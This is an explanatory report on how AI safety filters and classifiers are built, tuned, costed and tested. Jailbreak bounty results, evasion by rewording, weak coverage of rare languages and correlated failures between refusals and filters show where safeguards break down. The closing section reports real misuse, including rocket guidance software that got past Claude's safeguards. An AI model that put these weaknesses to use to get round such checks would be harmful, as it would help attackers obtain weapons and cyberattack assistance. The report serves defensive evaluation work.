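Once a developer has chosen a tolerable flag rate, they can use a sample of ordinary traffic to set the threshold. Suppose the target rate is 0.1% and the sample contains 100,000 conversations. The filter scores each conversation by the highest score it reaches at any point. The developer then sets the threshold just below the 100th-highest score, so that the filter would flag 100 conversations.

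Cunningham and colleagues set their 0.1% thresholds on WildChat this way. Nobody has to label the conversations first, but the flag rate equals the false-positive rate only if all the traffic is harmless. The same threshold can also produce a different rate on other traffic. On Anthropic's own traffic, these filters refused less than 0.1%.

The first-generation system had separate thresholds for requests and answers, so Sharma's team tried many pairs. They kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within several limits on false positives. For instance, the filters could increase refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations by at most half a percentage point.

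Google DeepMind instead assigns a weight to each type of error. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers choose the threshold that gives the lowest weighted error on a set of test conversations. A false positive on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false positive on a legitimate security question 2.

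These weights show that Google is much more willing to interrupt a security researcher than to interrupt an ordinary user, partly because security questions closely resemble attacks. A developer that cared more about missed attacks could use the same probe with a lower threshold.

### What the filters cost to run

Sharma and colleagues estimated that the first-generation filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They used Anthropic's prices and 1,000 real exchanges, which averaged about 19,300 tokens in the request and 600 in the answer. The input classifier therefore read about 97% of the tokens the two classifiers processed, and most of the filtering cost came from the requests.

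Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, using their own version of the first-generation design as the baseline:

| System | First check | Second check | Cost relative to first-generation design |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | Separate classifiers for request and answer | None | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier for the whole conversation | None | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | Small exchange classifier | Larger exchange classifier | 27.8% |
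| Production system | Probe | Probe and exchange classifier combined | 3.5% |

The last column compares each filter with the older filters, not with the model it protects. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the production system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. This isn't directly comparable to the earlier 23.7%, which was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Opus 4 costs more to run and the same filter would add a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. The table gives a better idea of how much the filters themselves improved.

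### Other probe designs

Google's probes are also in use on live services. Kramár and colleagues studied only requests, and left probes on answers for later work, but they had to solve a similar problem of turning many token scores into one decision. They also combined their probe with a language model, using two thresholds:

| Probe score | What happens |
|---|---|
| At or below *τ*₁ | The system treats the request as harmless |
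| Between *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ | A language model decides |
| At or above *τ*₂ | The system treats the request as harmful |

Anthropic's system always runs a second check when the probe gives a high score. Google's design acts on a very high score without a second check, which saves computation but leaves no chance to correct a false alarm with such a score. Sending about 8% of requests to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either Flash or the probe alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for every request. The margins of error overlap, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the savings.

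Long requests caused the most trouble. A simple probe that averages over the whole request missed 99.1% of attacks placed in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the harmful part. A moving average missed only 1.7%, but it flagged 13.6% of long, harmless prompts. Google's researchers selected a version that divides the request into windows of ten tokens, gives more weight to the most informative tokens in each window, and takes the highest result from any window. It missed 3.0% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

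These researchers trained the selected probe only on short prompts. In a separate test, training a probe on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. How a probe combines its scores can therefore matter as much as its training examples.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker has less control over a model's internal states than over its output. Google's results give some reason to doubt this. Its selected probe missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had reworded to disguise their purpose, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. Google tested cyberattack requests, not complete exchanges about weapons, so the result does not directly contradict Anthropic's tests.

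Other developers are making probes easier to adopt. Ant Group has released SingProbe for 29 open-weight models, along with software that runs it as part of normal text generation. SingProbe scores how risky the request is, how safe the answer is, and how likely the answer is to contain invented facts. The company reports that it adds less than 0.5% to the cost of serving a model. *PGuard* (2026) describes a similar system for models that handle images as well as text. That system updates its record of the conversation at every token.

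A developer still has to fit each probe to a particular model, because different models represent information differently. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) adds that a probe cannot check a request before the model starts processing it, and that a company using someone else's closed model cannot read its internal states. *ProbGuard* (2026) offers a partial solution. It estimates risk from the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, which requires access to those probabilities but not to internal states.

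### Filters that read a policy

Anthropic's classifiers learn from examples based on written rules, but they do not read the rules when they judge an answer. Changing what they block usually requires new examples and retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads the policy each time, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a label.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tests how accurately the filter does this. In the main test, the filter received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it gave the right label for every policy.

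| Model | Correct on every policy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1% |

The scores look low partly because the test is strict. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, but suppose there were ten and the filter's errors were independent. A filter that was right about each policy 92.6% of the time would be right about all ten only 46% of the time. The results show that training for this task helped, since both safeguard models scored more than 11 percentage points higher than the models they were trained from.

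On two public tests of content moderation, the differences were much smaller. The larger safeguard model had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%, while the model without the extra training had 80.4% and 76.7%. F1 combines how much harmful text a filter catches with how often its flags are correct. None of these results measures how well the filter detects help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and OpenAI added no biological or cybersecurity data when it trained the safeguard models.

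OpenAI states two main limits of classifiers that reason. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, so a developer may prefer one for complex risks. Reasoning about every piece of text is also slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal Safety Reasoner checks. OpenAI sometimes shows the user an answer while the Safety Reasoner is still checking it, and steps in if the check finds a problem. This reduces waiting, but the user may already have seen the harmful text.

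The written reasoning can help a developer understand a decision, but OpenAI warns that it may contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy. *LPG* (2026) describes a related problem, in which models that reason freely pay too little attention to the policy and fall back on their earlier safety training. Its filter instead follows fixed steps, identifying the purpose of the text, selecting the relevant rules and checking each one before giving a verdict.

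*AdaGuard* (2026) tries to reduce the computation used for reasoning. For each rule, the filter predicts whether the case is difficult. It writes out its reasoning for difficult cases and gives an immediate verdict for the rest. This resembles a cascade within a single model and has the same weakness, because a case that the filter wrongly classifies as easy gets no closer examination.

*BARRED* (2026) argues that filters able to follow any policy are less accurate than filters trained for one task, and need much larger models. It proposes training a separate filter for each policy on artificial examples, which is close to Anthropic's approach. These filters are faster and more accurate, but their rules can't be changed instantly.

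## When does a filter make up for weak refusals?

A filter makes up for weak refusals if the model and the filter together give out no more dangerous help than a model that refuses well would give out alone. A simple model of the risk multiplies three rates:

*risk per request* = *c* × *m* × *q*

The compliance rate *c* is the share of dangerous requests that the model tries to answer. The miss rate *m* is the share of those answers that the filter lets through. The rate *q* is the chance that an answer the filter lets through is correct enough to be useful.

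Suppose two models both give correct answers 60% of the time when they comply. Model A complies with 5% of dangerous requests and has no filter. Model B complies with 90%, but a filter checks its answers and misses 5% of the dangerous ones.

| System | Compliance rate | Miss rate | Chance of a correct answer | Risk per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, no filter | 5% | 100% | 60% | 3.0% |
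| Model B with the filter | 90% | 5% | 60% | 2.7% |
| Model A with the same filter | 5% | 5% | 60% | 0.15% |

Model B with its filter is slightly safer than Model A without one, even though Model B complies 18 times as often. Model B remains safer as long as the filter misses fewer than 5.6% of its dangerous answers, which is Model A's compliance rate divided by Model B's. Refusals still have value, because with the same filter Model A's risk is one-eighteenth of Model B's.

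A developer who moves to a more capable model needs a better filter to keep the risk the same, even if the new model refuses just as often. If Model B were right 90% of the time, its risk would rise to about 4.1%, and the filter could miss no more than 3.7% of Model B's answers to match Model A.

### When refusal and filtering fail together

The formula requires the filter's miss rate on answers in which the model complied. Developers often instead measure the miss rate on a fixed collection of harmful text, much of which their model would never have written or answered.

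Suppose a developer tests a filter on 1,000 dangerous requests and it misses 50, or 5%. The model refuses 950 of them and complies with the other 50. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, the filter will miss two or three of the 50 requests that the model complies with. But requests that get past the model's refusals may also tend to get past the filter. If 25 of the filter's 50 misses are requests that the model complies with, the filter misses 50% of the requests it needs to catch. The risk for Model A with a filter is then 5% × 50% × 60% = 1.5%, ten times the figure in the table.

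Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, express this with a correlation. If two safeguards fail on a request with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the probability that both fail is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

When the correlation *ρ* between the model's failures to refuse and the filter's misses is zero, the probability that both fail is *p*₁*p*₂. In the example, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both 5%, and a correlation of about 0.47 raises the filter's miss rate from 5% to 50% on the harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

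This effect is small for a model that seldom refuses. If Model B answered 900 of the 1,000 requests and all 50 of the filter's misses fell among them, the miss rate for those 900 would be only 5.6%. Correlated failure is mainly a problem for developers who count on refusals and a filter as two layers of protection. With a model like B, the bigger worry is that attackers will send requests unlike the ones in the test.

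*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured the overlap directly. The experiment used 647 harmful requests from public test sets, each in three wordings with the same aim. The model Gemma-4-31B-IT had eight chances to answer each one. It answered 12 of the requests in one wording, 71 in another and 340 in the third. It always refused 344 of the requests in the first wording but answered them in another, and two automated graders agreed that 297 of these had produced at least one harmful answer.

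Karne then ran seven input filters on the same requests, setting each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts. Four filters read the request's text, and the other three read Gemma's internal states. The table gives their results for the wording that Gemma answered most often. The last column covers the 344 requests for which the wording changed whether Gemma answered.

| Filter | Caught, of requests the model refused | Caught, of requests the model answered | Missed, of the 344 newly answered requests |
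|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |

Every filter did better on the requests that Gemma refused than on those it answered. The wording of the test requests made an even larger difference. A developer who tested Qwen3Guard only on the wording that Gemma almost always refused would have measured a miss rate of about 1%, but the filter missed 74% of the requests that Gemma answered in the third wording.

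Karne traces much of the overlap to a stylistic feature that both Gemma and the filters treated as a sign of harm, although it was unrelated to what the user wanted. Adding more filters of the same kind therefore helped little. When Karne held the combined false-positive rate at 1%, all seven filters together let through 184 of the 344 requests, more than the best filter let through on its own.

Retraining the filter worked better. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings. It then caught 89% of the held-out harmful requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%, but it also flagged 9.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 0.4%. Adding a standard set of harmless but alarming-looking prompts to the training data barely reduced those false positives and wiped out the retrained filter's gains on other harmful test sets, probably because the added prompts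 resembled real attacks in style and the filter learned to treat that style as safe.

All seven filters Karne tested screened the request, so the results don't cover output filters, which screen the answer. A useful answer has to contain the dangerous information in some form, however the user asked for it, which is a reason to expect less overlap between refusals and output filters.

Alotaibi and Ahmed looked for overlap between seven safeguards by running an automated attack against each one separately on Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, using 100 harmful tasks. The attack tended to succeed on the same tasks whichever safeguard it faced. But it also tended to succeed on the same tasks when they ran it twice with no safeguard, with a correlation of 0.62 between runs. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that. Some tasks are easier to get answers to, which could explain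 much of the overlap.

A developer has to deal with the overlap, whatever causes it. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted the combined system's failure rate from tests of its separate parts, and the real rate was higher in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. The combined system also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%. Testing the parts separately therefore made the system look safer and more usable than it was.

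The miss rate also depended on the attack. One safeguard, a separate classifier, cut the first attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a second automated attack succeeded 19% of the time against it with one-thirtieth of the search effort. Vicuna is a weak model by current standards and these exact rates may not carry over, but a sixfold change in the miss rate would overturn the comparison between Models A and B.

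### What repeated tries do to the risk

A risk of 2.7% per request sounds small, but an attacker can ask again. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.027)ⁿ

This gives Model B a risk of about 50% after 25 tries and about 93.5% after 100. Model A, with strong refusals and no filter, has a similar risk, about 95% after 100 tries. To keep the risk over 100 tries below 5%, Model B's filter could miss only about one dangerous answer in 1,000.

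Bans can make a large difference because most failed attempts leave a record. Model B tries to answer 90% of dangerous requests and its filter flags 95% of those, or 85.5% of all dangerous requests. If the provider closes an account at its third flag, the attacker has about a 9% chance of getting a useful answer first. Ten accounts would raise that chance to about 61%, so the provider also has to recognise when several accounts belong to one person.

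The same rule would catch some innocent people. A user who has 1,000 harmless conversations, each with a 0.1% chance of a false positive, has about an 8% chance of reaching three flags. This is a good reason to have a person look at the conversations before closing an account.

Real tries are not independent. A repeated request may fail every time for the same reason, which would make the 93.5% too high. Attackers can also learn from their failures, which would make it too low.

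The simple formula is also limited because building a weapon takes more than one answer. Sharma and colleagues argue that non-experts must reliably get detailed, correct answers to most of the questions that come up, because they can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The team sketches a model in which a project has many steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If a ten-step project needed a detailed answer at every step, the attacker would succeed about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). Sharma and colleagues stress that the model is only an illustration, since real steps are neither independent nor equally hard.

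Repeated tries also weaken this protection. If an attacker made 100 tries at each of ten steps, Model B's risk of 2.7% per try would give them about a 51% chance of obtaining all ten answers. This assumes the attacker can recognise the correct answer at each step, which a non-expert would struggle to do.

A universal jailbreak is a strategy that works on most questions in a domain. Once someone has found it, success on one question makes success on the next much more likely, so multiplying the separate chances no longer gives the chance of succeeding on all of them. This is why Anthropic judges its filters mainly by whether people can find a universal jailbreak and how long it takes them.

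### Tests on models that seldom refuse

Two studies added filters to models that complied with many harmful requests. Neither study included people trying to defeat the filter, so the results reflect ordinary use better than a determined attack.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* tests a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. It compares the model alone with two systems that add Jev, a filter that returns the probability that a text is harmful. The first system blocks any prompt that scores 0.5 or higher. The second blocks prompts only at 0.9 or higher, lets through those below 0.3, and uses Jev to check the model's answers to prompts that score in between.

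| System | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Input filter | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Looser input filter with some output checks | 5.6% | 4.0% |

The input filter, Jev, made up for most of the missing refusals. It missed 17 of the 527 harmful prompts that the model answered on its own (3.2%) and five of the 193 that the model refused (2.6%). These rates are similar, so there is little sign that the filter tends to fail on the same prompts as the model.

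The average combines very different rates for the two sources of harmful prompts. With the input filter, the system answered 0.4% of the AdvBench prompts, which are mostly blatant, but 7.5% of the XSTest prompts, which resemble harmless questions. With the looser filter and output checks, it answered 0.6% of those from AdvBench and 18.5% of those from XSTest.

The output check contributed little. Without it, the looser system would have answered 6.5% of the harmful prompts instead of 5.6%, and would have refused 1.6% of the harmless ones instead of 4.0%. The check blocked seven of the 36 answers it received to harmful prompts and six of the 43 to harmless prompts, so it barely distinguished the two groups. This was a hard test, because the check received only borderline cases and processed each answer without the question. Some answers to the harmful prompts may also have been safe to release.

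One of the researchers read a random sample of 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and judged 34 harmful, which suggests the model gave harmful answers to about 62% of the prompts, not 73.2%. Even the harmful answers may have been of little use, since the model is small and the researchers limited its answers to 120 tokens.

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) provides a better test of output filtering. The researchers studied eight open-weight models that could read web pages, and found that reading a relevant page made the models more likely to comply with a harmful request. Even pages that argued against the harmful behaviour had this effect, though it was weaker. The researchers then passed the models' answers through Llama Guard 3, which read each answer together with the request.

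| How the model got the page | Harmful answers before filtering | Harmful answers after filtering | Share of harmful answers missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No page | 24.6% | 3.6% | 15% | 7–9% |
| Page included in the prompt | 37.9% | 5.0% | 13% | 14–18% |
| Model fetched the page before seeing the request | 38.1% | 4.3% | 11% | 15–19% |
| Model fetched the page as part of the request | 46.4% | 5.1% | 11% | 21–25% |

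Each miss rate in the fourth column is the rate of harmful answers after filtering divided by the rate before it. The miss rates did not rise as the models complied more often. Measured by the rate of harmful answers, the filter more than made up for the lost refusals. In the worst case, it cut that rate from 46.4% to 5.1%, far below the 24.6% for the models with no page and no filter.

With the same filter in place, models that fetched a page still gave 42% more harmful answers than models that didn't. Nawal and colleagues also ran Llama Guard on the web pages before the model read them, but it flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly supported the harmful behaviour. Checking the answers was much more effective than checking the pages, because the harmful details often came from the model's own knowledge rather than from the page.

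The false positive rates of 21% to 25% probably do not apply to ordinary traffic, where they would be intolerable. The requests in this test were all harmful, so a false positive seems to mean an answer that the filter blocked but the automated grader rated safe. Many users would not miss such an answer, but the rate still shows that the filter got part of its effect by blocking a lot of text it did not need to block.

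Llama Guard, a general-purpose filter, had a miss rate of 11% to 15% in this test. In the earlier example, Model B's filter could miss at most 5.6%, so a filter with Llama Guard's miss rate could not bring a model that complies with 90% of dangerous requests down to the level of one that refuses 95% of them.

### How the first-generation classifiers held up

Anthropic's weapons filters have undergone much harder tests, including some in which people earned money for defeating them. The first-generation classifiers went through an automated test, a bounty programme and a public challenge.

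The automated test used 10,000 machine-generated prompts, and the filters raised the share of blocked attempts from 14% to over 95%. The filters missed about 5% of the attacks that would have succeeded without them, so this system closely resembles Model B. So many attacks succeeded without the filters because the researchers had kept only prompts that could draw a harmful answer from a model with no refusal training.

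People were less successful against an earlier prototype, whose filters covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 took an active part. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

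The participants sent in 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nine met that standard on more than six questions. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question at half detail, but only four answered the hardest.

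The tradeoff was that the prototype produced many false positives. It would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's public website, so it was not viable as a commercial product.

Sharma's team then ran a random 10% of the attackers' prompts with different parts of the protection switched on. This test is the closest to a direct comparison of refusals and filters.

| Protection | Share of attacks that succeeded |
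|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and an input filter | 2% |
| Refusal training, an input filter and an output filter | 0.5% |

Refusal training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that worked on the unprotected model. The two filters together stopped about 96% of the remaining attacks, and the output filter stopped three-quarters of those that got past the input filter. If the filters had done equally well on a model without refusal training, about 0.6% of attacks would have succeeded, hardly more than the 0.5% that succeeded with the training. This is an extrapolation, because the researchers do not report testing that combination.

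The prompts in this comparison came from people who were attacking the filtered system. Many had changed their questions so much to avoid the filters that even an unprotected model gave them nothing harmful, which is why the first figure is only 16%. Most of the prompts were also failed attempts against these same filters, which partly explains the low success rate at the bottom of the table. An improved version of the filters did even better on the same prompts while refusing only about 1.7% of website traffic, but the attackers had not written them to defeat that version.

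In February 2025, Anthropic opened an improved system to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

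Hundreds of people failed and one found a method that worked on everything, so the 95% figure from the automated test does not mean that one attacker in 20 succeeds. If that method had become public, the miss rate for anyone who used it would have been close to 100% until Anthropic changed the filters.

Two features of the challenge made it easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have watched for and investigated accounts that repeatedly set off the filters, and retrained the filters on what those accounts were doing.

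### How the second generation compares

Cunningham and colleagues paid attackers to test the same four systems whose costs they compared. The attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

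| System | Queries from attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Reported time to find them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 27 hours on average for the four that answered all eight questions |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 100 hours for the one that answered all eight |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 33 hours on average |
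| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 30 hours |

The production system had the lowest rate, with attackers finding one high-risk vulnerability in about 1,740 hours. That discovery took 30 hours, longer than the fastest discovery against any of the other systems. No attacker found a way to get the system to answer all eight questions, even at half detail.

These rates can't be used as the miss rate *m* in the formula, because an attacker may send thousands of queries while developing one method and can then use that method as often as the provider allows. The hours are more informative because they roughly indicate how much skilled work an attacker needs to get past the filter. Thirty hours would deter a casual user but not a well-funded group, although such a group might also have less need of a chatbot's help.

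The differences between the newer systems could easily be due to chance. If the production system had been no better than the two-stage cascade, 198,000 queries would still have revealed at most one vulnerability almost half the time. Even if it had been as weak as the first-generation design, the chance of a result this good would have been about 12%. The evidence that the newer designs improved on the first generation is stronger when the three are combined. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, less than half the first-generation rate.

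No participant in the bounty programme found a method that got fully detailed answers to every question from the two-stage cascade. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty hunters may therefore find few jailbreaks in a system that better-equipped attackers can break. The paper reports no such break of the production system, and it does not say whether the same experts tried.

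### Getting past the filter can spoil the answer

The formula's last term, the chance that the answer is correct, can fall when an attacker evades a filter. Many methods of evasion force the model to work under awkward conditions, so it makes more mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks that could get past the first-generation filters. They applied each attack to harmless questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science problems, and counted Claude Opus 4's correct answers.

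| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No attack | 74.2% |
| Attack 1 | 49% |
| Attack 2 | 32.3% |

Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Under the second attack, the model scored only slightly higher.

An attacker who evades the filter this way gets a much less reliable assistant. Suppose Model B's chance of a correct answer fell in the same proportion, from 60% to about 40% under the first attack or 26% under the second. If the attack also raised the filter's miss rate to 50%, the risk per request would be about 18% or 12%, compared with 27% if quality had not dropped. The drop in quality lowers the risk, but by far less than the higher miss rate raises it.

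The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that people could find others that do less damage to the model's answers. Attackers will keep whichever method gives the best answers, so an average over many methods would exaggerate the protection. Multiple-choice questions are also only a rough stand-in for long technical instructions, in which one mistake can ruin the result.

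A developer can use this effect when testing a filter. Counting the attacks that get through treats a garbled answer the same as a perfect one. Anthropic's graders compare each answer with what an unprotected model would have written, which combines *m* and *q* in one measurement. In the first bounty programme, however, many of the highest-scoring reports exploited flaws in the grading, and Sharma's team thinks the answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

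### How far the comparisons can be trusted

The four systems in the second-generation comparison protected three different models. The first-generation filters protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade protected Claude Opus 4, and the production system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this difference matters little, because earlier work found that the filter affects a system's resistance to attack more than the model does. That is plausible, given how little refusal training added in the test of separate parts. But a more capable model may be better at following an attacker's complicated instructions.

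The rules also changed, and the highest bounty ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. Before testing the cascade and the production system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with their grading criteria, and shifted the rewards toward attacks that answered every question. The sample questions probably helped attackers, while the new rewards may have led them to ignore weaknesses that would have counted as high-risk but not universal. Which effect was larger is unclear.

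Attackers in the second-generation tests reported their own hours. For the first programme, Sharma's team estimated hours from usage logs, calibrated the estimates with participants' own reports, and warned that the total may be too high.

Independent results would settle some of these doubts, but the published accounts contain very few. Anthropic says that the UK government's AI Security Institute and the companies Haize Labs and Gray Swan attacked prototypes of the first generation. Cunningham and colleagues thank the same institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking versions of the newer system. Neither account gives the number of attempts, the hours or the success rates for these tests. All the rates for Constitutional Classifiers therefore come from Anthropic's own programmes, and the footnote about the cascade does not identify the experts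 who broke it.

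## What harmful content does a filter miss when the model complies?

A single miss rate combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies. A filter can misclassify the kind of text its developers trained it to catch, or fail on a language or format that was rare in its training data. Better training helps with both. If the developers never trained it on a particular harm, they have to build another filter or rely on the model to refuse. Other answers are harmful only because of who is asking or what they plan to do, which the filter may be unable to detect. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a task with tools, the harmful content may be in a file or a command instead of the final message.

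### Misses on familiar subjects

Many published miss rates come from companies testing their own filters. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) independently compares 23 output filters, some purpose-built and others general language models prompted to judge the text. It does not include Anthropic's weapons filters, because the company does not offer them separately from its models.

An "uncensored" model, which rarely refuses, wrote 1,000 harmful answers in ten categories and 300 harmless ones. The filters tested caught between 18.0% and 96.1% of the harmful answers. The table shows how much the best five missed. The differences between their overall rates are too small to rank them.

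| Filter | All harmful answers | Mass-casualty weapons | Cyberattacks | Self-harm | Manipulation and fraud | Cheating and spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3.9% | 0% | 2.0% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 4.2% | 0% | 1.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.6% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 4.8% | 10.8% | 17.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.6% | 7.8% | 16.8% |
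| PolyGuard-Qwen | 5.7% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 12.0% | 13.0% | 17.8% |

All five filters missed far more answers about cheating and spam than about weapons. That suits a developer worried about weapons, but each category had only 100 answers, so a filter that caught all 100 could still have a true miss rate of nearly 4%. In the earlier example of an attacker with 100 tries, the limit for Model B's filter was about 0.1% of dangerous answers.

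The test was also fairly easy. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases, long conversations and agents. They read 200 of the harmful answers to check their quality, but did not check whether the instructions would work. Ministral's narrow lead may be partly due to the test itself, because Ministral and the model that wrote the answers both derive from Mistral's models. After an early version of the test gave Ministral a suspiciously high score, the researchers had another model paraphrase the machine-written text.

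Whether answers are easier to judge than requests depends on the test. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a filter, missed 35.4% of the harmful requests in this comparison but only 7.9% of the harmful answers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a report on an open-weight output filter, found the reverse on a set of prompts and answers published with the filter WildGuard. The developers' request filter had an F1 score of 95.9% because the attacks were easy to spot, but their answer filter scored only 71.9%. An uncensored model tends to state the harm openly, but a model that half-complies with a jailbreak may not. The half-compliant answers are a better guide to what a filter will face in use.

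Some apparent misses are disagreements about what counts as harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the filter's developers, found that safety policies are inconsistent across public tests and filters. Qwen3Guard therefore has a middle label, "controversial", which the strict mode in the table counts as harmful. If Waibl and colleagues had counted controversial text as harmless, the filter's miss rate would have risen from 4.2% to 11.2%.

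### Rare languages and formats

Filters are trained mostly on English and a few other widely used languages, and they usually perform only slightly worse in those other languages than in English. *Exstill* (2026) compares six filters, two of them the developer's own, on 72,229 items from public tests in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. When judging answers in the other five languages instead of English, five of the filters lost between 1.2 and 2.6 points of F1, and the sixth lost 8 points, falling from 68.1% to 60.1%.

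Filters perform worse in languages with little training data. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tests filters on policies and conversations in African languages. Every family of models did best in English, where one Qwen model scored 98.56% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 97.26%. The paper calls such results a "deceptive ceiling" because the performance does not carry over to the other languages tested. A developer who tests only in English could therefore release a filter without knowing how much more harmful content it misses in other languages.

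If a filter flags almost nothing in a language, it will rarely interrupt users by mistake, and that low false-positive rate can hide how much harmful text it misses. *BabelSafe* (2026), a comparison of 11 multilingual filters, highlights a low false-positive rate only when the filter also catches at least half of the unsafe text.

The newest models' own behaviour seems to depend less on language. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeats an older experiment in which models gave more unsafe answers in languages such as Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Among 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, the gap had largely closed, and for leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google it was within one percentage point. Refusals may therefore compensate for a small filter's weakness in some languages. A model that seldom refuses lacks that protection, and it may write just as capably in those languages.

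The format of a text can also make it harder to filter. The Qwen3Guard developers describe a reasoning model's working notes as a new challenge for filters because they are often informal, unstructured and long. A developer who shows users those notes has to filter them too, since they can contain the same information as the answer. Length alone can make a badly designed filter fail, as happened with Google's simplest probe.

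### Harms the filter does not cover

By design, a weapons filter does not flag most crimes. Anthropic describes the deployment measures introduced with Claude Opus 4 as "narrowly focused" on certain tasks in developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The narrow scope reduces false positives, but it leaves every other harm to the model's refusals, other filters, or investigators who review accounts afterwards.

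Broader filters have gaps as well. Waibl and colleagues also tested how well filters recognised harmful requests. Google's ShieldGemma 2B flagged 58 of 100 requests about mass-casualty weapons but none of the 100 about cyberattacks. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 88% of the weapons requests and 38% of those about manipulation and fraud. A company that chose either filter based on its results in one category would badly misjudge how well it works in another.

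For a harm that no filter covers, the miss rate is 100%. Model B from the earlier example would then give useful help with 54% of dangerous requests, compared with 3% for Model A. The two were about equally risky when Model B had a good filter, but on subjects that filter doesn't cover, Model B is 18 times as likely to give useful help with a dangerous request.

Anthropic's investigators found several serious cases at the edge of what the company's filters covered. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but let others through, and the group went on to test-fire a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, because members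 of the group returned within hours to ask Claude why. In another case, a researcher in China built a suite of about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and revised it through 12 versions.

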